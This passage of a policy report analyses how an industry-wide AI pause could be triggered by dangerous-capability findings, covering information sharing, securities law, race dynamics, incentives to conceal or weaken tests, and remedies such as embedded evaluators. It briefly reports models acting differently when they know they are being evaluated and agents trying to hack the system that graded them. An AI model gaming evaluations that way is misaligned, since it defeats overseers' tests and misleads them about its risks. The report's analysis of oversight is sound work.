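Kolt and colleagues suggest giving officials the full report and rivals a version without the developer's name. They concede that rivals may guess the name from the tests described. With six frontier developers, a rival has only five candidates to consider, and one of them may have given itself away by just having postponed a release.

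Journalists and courts may also ask for the notice. A reporter can request it from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency would probably refuse because the Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. California exempts SB 53 reports from requests under its own records law, so protection for a copy the state passed to a federal agency would depend on the federal exemptions.

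A lawsuit is harder to resist. The subscribers who are suing four AI companies over an alleged deal to slow down would want any notice that led one company to stop because of another's finding. A judge can allow only the lawyers to see such a notice, but doesn't have to. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 offers a model for stronger protection. It exempts information that companies volunteer about critical infrastructure from public records requests, and it bars anyone from using that information directly in a civil suit without the company's consent. A pause law could treat compulsory notices the same way. This would protect the notice but not the facts in it, because plaintiffs could still demand the underlying test records from the company that made the finding.

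### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main channel between rival developers is an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards); threats, such as attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it; and "capabilities of concern", which include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

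If the virology company and its two rivals were members of the Frontier Model Forum, the company could warn them through it today. But the Forum's information-sharing agreement is voluntary and covers only members. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI is not among them. Members may use what they learn only for listed safety purposes, such as better evaluations, safeguards and incident plans. In theory, this stops a rival from using the company's warning to catch up. But the full agreement isn't public, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders don't know whether or how the Forum enforces this limit.

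A year after the signing, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announced that members had shared information of all three kinds. Its examples are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, none of which is a threshold finding about a member's own model. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models through distillation, according to a post titled *Frontier Model Forum* that cites Bloomberg. Companies benefit from pooling information about attackers they have in common, but a company that reports a danger in its own unreleased model gives up more because it reveals its progress to competitors.

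The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep this kind of sharing separate from reports to government. It warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to reporting requirements, and it recommends voluntary channels for "precursor events" that fall short of a serious incident. A threshold finding would usually be such an event, so under this approach no developer would have to report one. The concern is reasonable, but a law can address it by making the finding itself trigger the duty to report. The developer would then have to notify the regulator whether or not it told the Forum, so the duty would give it no reason to withhold the finding from the Forum.

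### Government testers and confidential filings

Government testers receive information that companies don't give to rivals. Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, several developers committed to give the UK government early or priority access to models for safety research. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to major models before and after release. It and its British counterpart tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published reports on both. A pause needs roughly this arrangement, in which officials see more than they publish. But the institutes depended on the companies' cooperation and could not order a rival to do anything.

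SB 53 filings come closer to a notice because developers have to make them. The filings are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any has yet contained a threshold finding.

Some of what Kolt and colleagues proposed in 2024 now exists, mostly in weaker form.

| Proposal | Closest arrangement in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government receives test results and evidence of dangerous capabilities | Reports to the EU's AI Office by release; California's summaries of risk from internal use |
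| Other developers receive the same information about risks | The Forum's agreement, voluntary and for members only |
| Independent experts receive it too | Some companies' own outside reviewers |
| Only developers that contribute information receive any | The Forum shares only among members; whether each must contribute is not public |
| Penalties for false reports | California can fine large developers for materially false statements about catastrophic risk |

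President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report to the US government the results of safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The rule that companies must share information to receive it makes sense for a voluntary scheme, since it encourages them to join and prevents free-riding. It can't work for an industry-wide pause, because the regulator must also notify developers that never share anything, and one of them may be the developer that most needs to stop.

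Kolt and colleagues also left open whether developers should report at fixed times or when a model reaches a threshold. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) had already included threshold reporting among its voluntary options. A developer would inform the authorities when a model met a risk threshold and describe its proposed safeguards, then report again before deployment, once it had assessed the remaining risk. California and the EU have since mostly chosen fixed dates, which are easier to enforce but can mean that reports come too late.

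### When the finding moves share prices

Keeping a finding secret is harder now that more frontier developers have public shareholders, because anyone who knew of a coming pause order three weeks early could make a great deal of money trading their shares. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have been listed for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion, and Anthropic followed in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the headline of Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). At that value, a 5% move in its share price would change the company's value by about $75 billion.

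US securities law requires companies to disclose certain material information, which a reasonable investor would probably consider important, in regular reports, when they sell new shares and after certain events, such as cybersecurity incidents. It doesn't require them to publish every important fact immediately. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a public company has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material. A might therefore have to tell investors within the week if someone stole the virology model's weights, but it might have no clear duty to publish anything if it only discovered what the model could do.

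An order to halt training for 60 days, by contrast, would probably be material to A and to some of its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share-offering filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the business will lose to rivals if this fails. An order that stopped such work would affect the core of the plan. Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down alone, so investors would be even more surprised to learn that it had stopped without telling them.

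Silence can also make a company's earlier statements misleading. Anthropic warned investors in October that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). If this happened and Anthropic still described it as only a possibility in its next quarterly report, shareholders could argue that it had deceived them. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders of Google's parent company pursue a similar claim, after Google found a privacy flaw in its social network and did not disclose it.

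The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these rules, is reviewing what AI companies tell investors. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reports that the agency's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, said its main concern was making sure that "people are making accurate disclosures about material information". The SEC's staff said in 2024 that existing requirements could apply to AI, and an advisory committee recommended more specific disclosures in December 2025. Neither is a binding rule, so a developer with a threshold finding must work out its duties from general principles.

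Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation helps only a little. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that this status requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors therefore have more freedom to accept a costly pause, but no more freedom than other directors to mislead investors about it.

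Telling rivals creates another problem when they are also shareholders. Under the SEC's Regulation FD, a company that gives shareholders material information they are likely to trade on must publish it, unless they have agreed to keep it confidential. Amazon and Google compete with Anthropic and have invested in it, so Anthropic would want such an agreement before warning them directly. If the regulator sent the warning instead, the rule would probably not apply, but staff who traded on the warning could still be guilty of insider trading.

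The rule on cybersecurity incidents lets a company postpone its disclosure for up to 30 days if the US Attorney General determines that publishing would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The Attorney General can extend the delay by another 30 days, and by more in extraordinary cases. A pause law could follow this precedent for the details of a finding. It would have to forbid everyone who knew of the finding from trading, and forbid A from selling new shares in the meantime.

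The existence of a standstill would be much harder to hide, since thousands of employees at six companies would see their training runs stop. The regulator would do better to announce it to everyone at once, outside trading hours, naming the field, the activities it covers and the date it lapses. Investors could then estimate the cost of the interruption without learning how A's model worked. Some would sell because of findings that turned out to be wrong, but a brief fall in share prices does less harm than three weeks of rumours and trading by insiders.

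### When knowing a rival's progress makes a race worse

Rivals who receive a warning also learn how far the reporting developer has got. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which such knowledge can increase the risk of disaster.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, called enmity, is 1 when the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose.

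Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing, where e is the enmity between teams, so the cut raises the team's expected payoff by seε/μ. It also raises the risk of disaster by ε if the team wins, which has probability 1/n, and this lowers the expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises with a larger μ, which makes capability matter more than corner-cutting.

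When every team knows every other team's capability, a leader with a close rival has a strong reason to be reckless. If its lead over the second team is 0.3 and e is 1, the leader can win with a safety level of 0.3, because the second team could not overtake it even by dropping all precautions. But the leader then has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

The table applies the model's formulas to three developers. The last three columns give the probability of disaster.

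| μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but frontier developers don't have that option because they know their own models well. A warning to rivals moves developers from the fourth column towards the fifth. This raises the risk by three points in the first row and seven in the second, and lowers it by about nine in the last. Armstrong and colleagues note this exception, saying that openness can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little. With these numbers, halving the enmity always reduces the risk by more than a warning could increase it.

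The model also assumes that every team already knows how dangerous its choices are. B learns from a threshold finding that A is ahead, but B may also learn that the danger is real, and might then become more careful. The model leaves out this second effect, so it can't show whether warning rivals would do more harm than good.

The result doesn't apply during a binding pause, provided the regulator can enforce it. The race is dangerous in the model because each team chooses its own safety level. If a rule forced every team to choose s = 1, each team's score would fall by the amount of safety it had to add. The most capable team would then lead and the risk would be zero, whatever the teams knew about each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to depart from their individually best choices in this way when a race is particularly dangerous. A real order would cover only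 some activities, and only for a time. B could still cut corners in work the order didn't cover, or once released from the order, when it would know how far behind it was.

The most dangerous time is after the regulator warns developer B about developer A's finding but before it orders B to pause. During that time, B knows that A is ahead, and nothing stops B from hurrying. The regulator can remove this gap by sending the warning and the order in the same message. It should also leave out how far ahead A is, since B doesn't need to know that to pause.

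## Would developers stop testing or reporting?

Every procedure described so far begins with a notice from developer A, and A may prefer not to send one. If a report leads to a pause, A can avoid the pause by concealing the finding, testing its model so weakly that the model passes, setting its thresholds so high that no result reaches them, or never running the test. A trigger could then leave the public worse off than no trigger. Without one, A might have tested thoroughly and strengthened its own safeguards, because a bad result would have harmed it less.

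In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett expect the cost of a pause to also encourage developers to invest in safety research and share the results, so that their own and their rivals' models pass the tests. But evasion saves the same money and is usually quicker. Alaga and Schuett concede that they have no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits, and they list developers training models merely to pass the tests among the main obstacles.

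### When reporting pays

In the earlier example with two developers, each company loses 5 in a race and 2 in a joint pause. Here the 5 represents the expected harm from a disaster and the 2 represents lost business. A company that counted all of the harm would report, since losing 2 is better than losing 5. But most of the victims would be strangers. If A bears only a fifth of the harm, it loses 1 by concealing the finding and racing, and 2 by reporting, so it conceals. It would report only if it bore at least two fifths of the harm.

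Even a fifth may be too high for the worst disasters. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. The shareholders of a company worth $1.5 trillion can't lose more than their shares, so they would bear less than a tenth of a loss that size. The people who run the company may still care about the deaths, and they and their families would be at risk too.

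A penalty can make up the difference. A developer that weighs only its own costs will report if

p × F + h ≥ C

where p is the chance that the regulator discovers the concealment, F is the penalty, h is the expected harm that the developer itself would bear if it carried on, and C is the cost of the pause to the developer.

Suppose, for illustration, that a pause would cost A $500 million, and ignore h at first. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be too small to deter A, even if A were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion, which is enough to deter A if the chance of detection is at least one in three. If A also expects to bear $200 million of the harm itself, a one in five chance is enough. This calculation favours revenue-based fines like those in Anthropic's June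 proposal.

The cost of a pause depends on whether rivals stop too. If pausing alone would cost A $2 billion because rivals overtook it, a $1.5 billion fine would not deter A from concealing a finding, even if A were certain to be caught. A trigger lowers the cost by making rivals pause too, so A has less reason to conceal a finding than under a rule that stops only the company that reports.

A trigger also makes the regulator more likely to detect concealment. Once B reports a danger, the regulator tests every comparable model and may find from A's records that A had known for months. If each of five rivals has an 8% chance of finding and reporting the same capability, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%, which just meets the one-in-three requirement. This assumes the rivals decide independently, but they all have the same reasons to keep quiet.

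### Fines that discourage testing

A developer can avoid a penalty for concealment by not testing, because it then has no findings to conceal. Suppose A's new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A perfect test costs $5 million, a pause costs $500 million, and carrying on with a dangerous model would cost A itself $100 million. The regulator discovers half of all concealed findings and fines the developer $1.5 billion for each. The table gives A's expected cost in millions of dollars.

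| A's choice | No fines | Fine for concealment | Also a $60 million fine for skipping the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test and report | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Test and conceal | 15 | 90 | 90 |
| Skip the test | 10 | 10 | 70 |

Without fines, A does best by not testing. A fine for concealment makes reporting better for A than concealing, but skipping the test still costs only $10 million, so A has no reason to test and nobody learns whether the model is dangerous. A fine for skipping the test gives A a reason to run it. This fine can be a twenty-fifth of the fine for concealment because a missing test is easy to notice.

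A could then run a careless test. If that test costs the same as a careful one but misses seven dangerous models in ten, A's expected cost falls from $55 million to $27 million. The regulator can easily see that A ran a test, but not how hard A tried. Companies have reasons to test well that the table leaves out, such as customers who ask for the results and staff who would leave if the company stopped looking. In this example, those reasons would have to be worth $28 million to A to offset the saving from a careless test.

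### Weak tests in 2025 and 2026

Developers already had reasons to rush testing before anyone proposed tying a pause to the results. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers from several months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

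Developers can also choose which version of a model to test. In the same month, Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model but entered a different version, tuned for conversation, in LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots. Meta wanted a high score, but a company that wanted a low score on a weapons test could choose its version in the same way. The tested and released versions can differ even without such a motive. *Coordinated Pausing* points out that the version of GPT-4 that auditors tested differed from the one OpenAI released.

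Apollo Research, a non-government group that tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model is a weakness in itself. It argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it. The danger also depends on things that a test of the model alone doesn't measure, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use.

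Models themselves can make a test unreliable. In research with OpenAI, Apollo found that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated or overseen. Amodei says the agents in the Hugging Face break-in tried to hack into the system that graded their performance. If a model behaved this way during a biology test, its developer could report a falsely reassuring result in good faith.

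These cases show that tests are often weak, but none shows a developer weakening a dangerous-capability test to stay below a threshold. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies told the Senate in a September letter that AI companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". The letter doesn't name the incidents, and its signatories were campaigning for regulation.

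There is also evidence that developers report honestly. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced precautionary findings in 2025, and OpenAI announced its suspicion about Astra within a day. But each company chose its own restrictions after those announcements and could lift them itself. Their conduct is therefore good evidence that developers will report when they keep control of what follows, but poor evidence of what they would do if a report triggered a 60-day pause.

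### South Africa after Omicron

Governments face a similar choice when they detect an infectious disease. The International Health Regulations require them to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. But other countries may respond by closing their borders.

On 24 November 2021 South Africa reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron. Within two days Britain and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from South Africa and several of its neighbours. The American ban lasted until 31 December. South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Dutch scientists later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it, but the Netherlands escaped the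 bans imposed on South Africa.

Catherine Worsnop, a political scientist, studied the wider pattern in *Concealing Disease* (2019) and linked delays in reporting outbreaks to the prospect of trade and travel barriers. This link can't prove that fear of barriers caused any particular delay, since a poor country may also report late because it has few laboratories. But it is consistent with what the deterrence condition predicts when the penalty for silence is small and the losses from reporting are large.

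South African scientists kept reporting new variants after Omicron, announcing BA.4 and BA.5 in 2022. This is some evidence against the objection, but only for people in a similar situation. The scientists had a public duty and a scientific reputation to gain, and another laboratory would soon have found the virus anyway, whereas nobody outside the virology company can test its model.

The travel bans also differed from a trigger by singling out the country that reported and its neighbours, while countries with undetected cases carried on as before. An industry-wide pause stops the reporting developer's rivals too, though that developer still loses two months of work and may also be embarrassed at having built the model that failed.

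### Confidential reports in aviation

The United States created its system of confidential aviation reports after one airline's warning failed to reach another. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots didn't get the warning.

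The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason to distrust a programme run by the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons with the industry. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can also avoid a fine or a suspended licence. This immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

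The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, which is strong evidence that people will admit mistakes if they trust the recipient and don't expect punishment. The total is weaker evidence that they admit the most serious ones, because the system's immunity also encourages pilots to report trivial errors in case the FAA noticed them.

A developer can't get the same bargain from a trigger. A pilot who files a report keeps flying, but A has to stop training even if the regulator promises not to fine it for its finding. The regulator also can't remove A's name from the notice, because the notice requires the regulator to test A's model. The aviation system is a better precedent for early signs that don't yet amount to a finding. A neutral body could collect them from staff at every developer, remove the names, and tell the regulator which tests to prepare,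 without stopping anyone's training.

### Remedies

Lawmakers could use six remedies against the four evasions. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Remedy | Concealing a finding | Testing weakly | Setting thresholds high | Skipping the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory outside tests | Strong | Strong, with enough time and access | Strong, if the regulator sets the thresholds | Strong |
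| Embedded evaluators | Strong, if they can tell the regulator | Moderate | Weak | Moderate |
| Whistleblower protection | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Moderate |
| Leniency for prompt reports | Moderate | None | None | None |
| Compensation | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Penalties for wilful ignorance | None | Weak | None | Strong, with a presumption of danger |

### Compulsory outside tests

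If a regulator's own testers run the test, developer A can't conceal the finding or choose how hard to look. But compulsory testing would achieve little if A could set the threshold for failing, which is one reason to have the government set the standards.

The testers need enough time and people. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that would require the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the less capacity the centre had, the less the requirement would constrain developers. A developer could gain by submitting a model when the testers were busiest.

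The EU's code of practice gives an idea of the work involved. As Kodama and Chen explain, it recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. It also has signatories use independent outside evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The six developers in the earlier example together release 24 models a year. At four weeks per model, testing one field would take 96 team-weeks a year, or about two full-time teams. Four fields, such as biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, would need about eight. A government could afford that, but developers may release several models in the same month, and few people can test for bioweapons.

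The exception for similar models also needs monitoring, because a developer that wants to avoid an outside test has a reason to describe its new model as no riskier than the last one. The developer may sincerely believe this because its own tests were weak.

Testers also need the right model. The EU code mentions access to versions with few or no safeguards, where such versions exist, because safeguards may block answers about viruses that the model could otherwise give in detail. *Coordinated Pausing* suggests that computing providers could compare hashes of the weights to confirm that the model in use is the one the auditors tested. It also suggests keeping test questions private and using long tests in which people interact with the model at several stages, which developers would find hard to train for.

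Private questions protect against a developer that trains its model to pass, but they can't help if the developer never submits the model for testing. The virology company might keep its model in-house and say it had nothing to test. Officials would then need someone inside the company to tell them the model existed.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators see material that a company doesn't publish. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's explanation of why Anthropic's long risk reports aren't enough: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

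In October Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and that it thinks evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

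OpenAI's version is narrower. Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have employee-like access, and on 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

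Transluce, a non-profit research lab, describes its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but it can't publish results about internal-only models. Its complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

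Under these terms, an evaluator who learned that an in-house model could help design a pathogen could tell the board's committee but not the public. That may be sensible, because the details could be dangerous. But for a trigger to work, the evaluator needs a legal right, and preferably a duty, to tell the regulator, whatever the contract says about publication. Under Amodei's September plan, embedded evaluators would report incidents. A law should have them report threshold findings too, because otherwise an evaluator might keep silent about a danger that had not yet harmed anyone.

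Apollo's pilot with OpenAI shows how a developer can limit what evaluators see without directly hiding anything. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who would spend four months examining training, evaluations and internal use. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that in early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had taken the full scope to be "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Nightingale researchers said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive conclusion.

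The dispute is only days old, and outsiders can't yet judge who is right. But it shows that a company that controls an assessment's scope can make an inconclusive result more likely, whether it intends to or not. An inconclusive result would help the company avoid setting off a trigger as much as a weak test would.

Apollo also negotiated protections that a law could copy. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. A regulator would learn something from such a refusal and could use its own powers to demand the records.

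Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. This raises a question about independence, because an evaluator that hopes to be bought by the company it evaluates has a reason to go easy on it. OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but a law would need stricter ones if an evaluator's finding could pause the whole industry.

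Embedded evaluators and large fines deter concealment much better together than either does alone. If evaluators inside A would discover a concealed finding half the time, a $1.5 billion fine gives A an expected loss of $750 million, more than the $500 million a pause would cost it. With California's $1 million fine, the expected loss is only $500,000, and A would conceal the finding if money were all it cared about.

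### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal things that a company keeps from its evaluators, including a decision not to run a test. *Coordinated Pausing* suggests that staff who learn of such a decision could tell an ethics board, an internal audit team or a regulator.

California and the EU already protect some employees who report concerns. Kodama and Chen explain that California protects risk staff who report a catastrophic danger, as well as any employee based there who reasonably believes that the employer has broken a state or federal law. Large developers must also let risk staff report concerns anonymously inside the company and give the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation. Signatories of the EU's code promise not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities, and the European AI Office has an online tool for receiving reports. Employees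 with contracts under EU law have also had enforceable protection since August 2026.

A duty to report threshold findings would extend California's whistleblower protection to more employees without further drafting. A company that conceals a finding now may not be breaking any law, so an employee outside the risk team might not be protected for reporting it. If the law required the report, concealing the finding would be a violation, and any employee in the state could report it safely. The outside biologists in the virology example might still need separate protection, because they aren't the company's employees.

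A finding is harder to conceal when more people know about it. If 20 people know and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting a concealed finding, the chance that at least one does is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If only three know, it is about 14%. Limiting access to a dangerous result reduces leaks, as the last section explained, but it also makes concealment easier. The regulator could avoid this conflict by requiring developers to register each test before running it and to record afterwards whether the model passed. Many employees could then know that the company had a finding, while only a few knew its details.

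Protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade someone to report concealment if their shares in the company are worth millions. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. At that rate, a $1.5 billion fine would bring an informant at least $150 million. A reward that large would raise the chance of detecting concealment, but it would also attract false or trivial reports, so the regulator should pay only after it has confirmed the concealment.

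### Leniency and compensation

Competition authorities use leniency to break up cartels. Under a policy the US Department of Justice adopted in 1993, the first company to confess before an investigation begins can automatically escape criminal charges. Applications then rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Leniency works well against cartels because each member fears that another will confess first.

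A developer that conceals its own finding has no partner who could report it. Leniency would help mainly after a mistake, for example if A discovered that its staff had withheld a result for two weeks. If A faced the full fine for reporting late, it would have little reason to stop concealing the result, so leniency would reduce the fine for each day A came forward earlier. A might also fear that B would soon report and expose it.

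The discount has to shrink quickly as a developer delays its report. If A could confess after two months and pay nothing, it would do best to conceal the finding, keep training, and confess when it heard that a rival was about to report. A full exemption for reports within 72 hours, and a fine that rose with each day afterwards, would remove that incentive. Leniency should also cover lesser faults that the report reveals, such as a badly kept training log, because a lawyer might otherwise advise A to say nothing. It should not cover preventing a regulator that has been told of the finding from testing the model.

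Compensation reduces a developer's loss from the pause instead of increasing the penalty for concealment. The US Department of Agriculture pays poultry farmers for birds they must destroy because of avian flu, but not for birds that have already died of it, so a farmer who reports an outbreak early is paid for more birds. A fund financed by all frontier developers could compensate A in a similar way. If five rivals each contributed $60 million, A's loss would fall from $500 million to $200 million. With a $1.5 billion fine and no other harm to A, the chance of detection needed to deter concealment would then fall from 33% to about 13%.

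Compensation is the only one of the six remedies that weakens the motive for all four evasions, since they are all ways to avoid the same loss. It doesn't remove the motive, though. In the earlier table, a $300 million payment would reduce the expected cost of testing and reporting from $55 million to $25 million, which is still more than the $10 million for skipping the test. A larger payment might tempt developers to report too much. Voters may also object to paying some of the world's richest companies for having built something dangerous, even if their competitors supply the money. The regulator could offer A a cheaper benefit by testing its safeguards first, which might let A return to work a little sooner.

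### Penalties for wilful ignorance

Courts can already punish people who take care not to know something. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a patent case from 2011, the Supreme Court held that a company is wilfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. Courts can then treat the company as if it had known. A developer might meet this standard if its scientists had warned that a model was probably dangerous and its managers had cancelled the biology test for that reason.

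It would be hard to prove that a developer cancelled a test to avoid a threshold finding. The regulator would need a message or a witness to show the managers' motive, and a careful company would give a different reason, such as a shortage of testers. The standard also wouldn't cover a developer that never wondered whether its model had crossed the threshold, ran a weak test in good faith, or set a high threshold before it had any results.

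A presumption of danger would be easier to enforce, because officials would not have to prove what anyone at the developer had known or intended. The law could treat a model as having a dangerous capability until it passed the regulator's named test. In the example above, A would have a 10% chance of a pause if it tested its model honestly. If it skipped the test, the regulator would restrict the model at once, so A would lose more by avoiding the test than by running it.

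The regulator could apply the presumption only to dangers for which it had already written a test. Anthropic's policy, for example, had no threshold for the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, so a regulator using the same list of thresholds would not have required a test for them. Developers should therefore also have to report unexpected dangerous capabilities that appear in other tests or in ordinary use, even though only their own staff and evaluators may be able to tell when a developer fails to report one.

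## Reporting a threshold in order to freeze competitors

Some developers may conceal a finding to avoid a pause, but others may want a pause because it would hurt their rivals more than it hurt them. According to *Coordinated Pausing*, a leader may dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back competitors that are about to catch up, and a developer that has fallen behind may trigger one to gain time. Alaga and Schuett raise the second possibility for schemes in which developers choose different auditors and everyone must pause if any model fails its auditor's test. A lagging developer could then hire the strictest auditor available and let its model fail a test that the leader's model never had to take.

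### Who gains from which pause

Suppose A is 30 days ahead of B and 90 days ahead of C, and a pause lasts 60 days. If all three stop training and releasing models but keep selling existing ones, A has the best product on the market for 90 days instead of 30. If the pause applies only to A and B, C catches up with B and ends up 30 days behind A. Which developer would want to trigger a pause therefore depends on its terms.

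| Term of the pause | Whom it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Existing products stay on sale | The leader | No new model competes with its best one |
| The strongest models come off the market | Laggards | The leader loses the product that sets it apart |
| Followers fall outside the pause | Followers | They keep working while others wait |
| Each developer resumes when its safeguards pass | Whoever prepared first | The reporting developer may have started before it gave notice |
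| Research on small models continues | Laggards with good researchers | The leader can't use its extra computing power |
| Developers share their safeguards | Laggards that neglected safety | They get the leader's work for nothing |

Alaga and Schuett see letting careless developers catch up on safety as a benefit of a pause, because it interrupts a race in which everyone cuts corners. The chance to catch up also gives a careless developer a reason to want a pause.

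### When a self-serving report pays

A developer that cares only about money gains from a self-serving report if

G > L + S

where G is its gain from its rivals' delay, L is its own loss from pausing, and S is the expected sanction for bad faith, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

Suppose developer A would gain $500 million from its rivals' delay and lose $300 million from its own. Without a sanction, a false report would gain A a net $200 million, so the expected sanction must exceed $200 million to deter it. If the regulator could prove bad faith in only one case in four, the fine would have to exceed $800 million.

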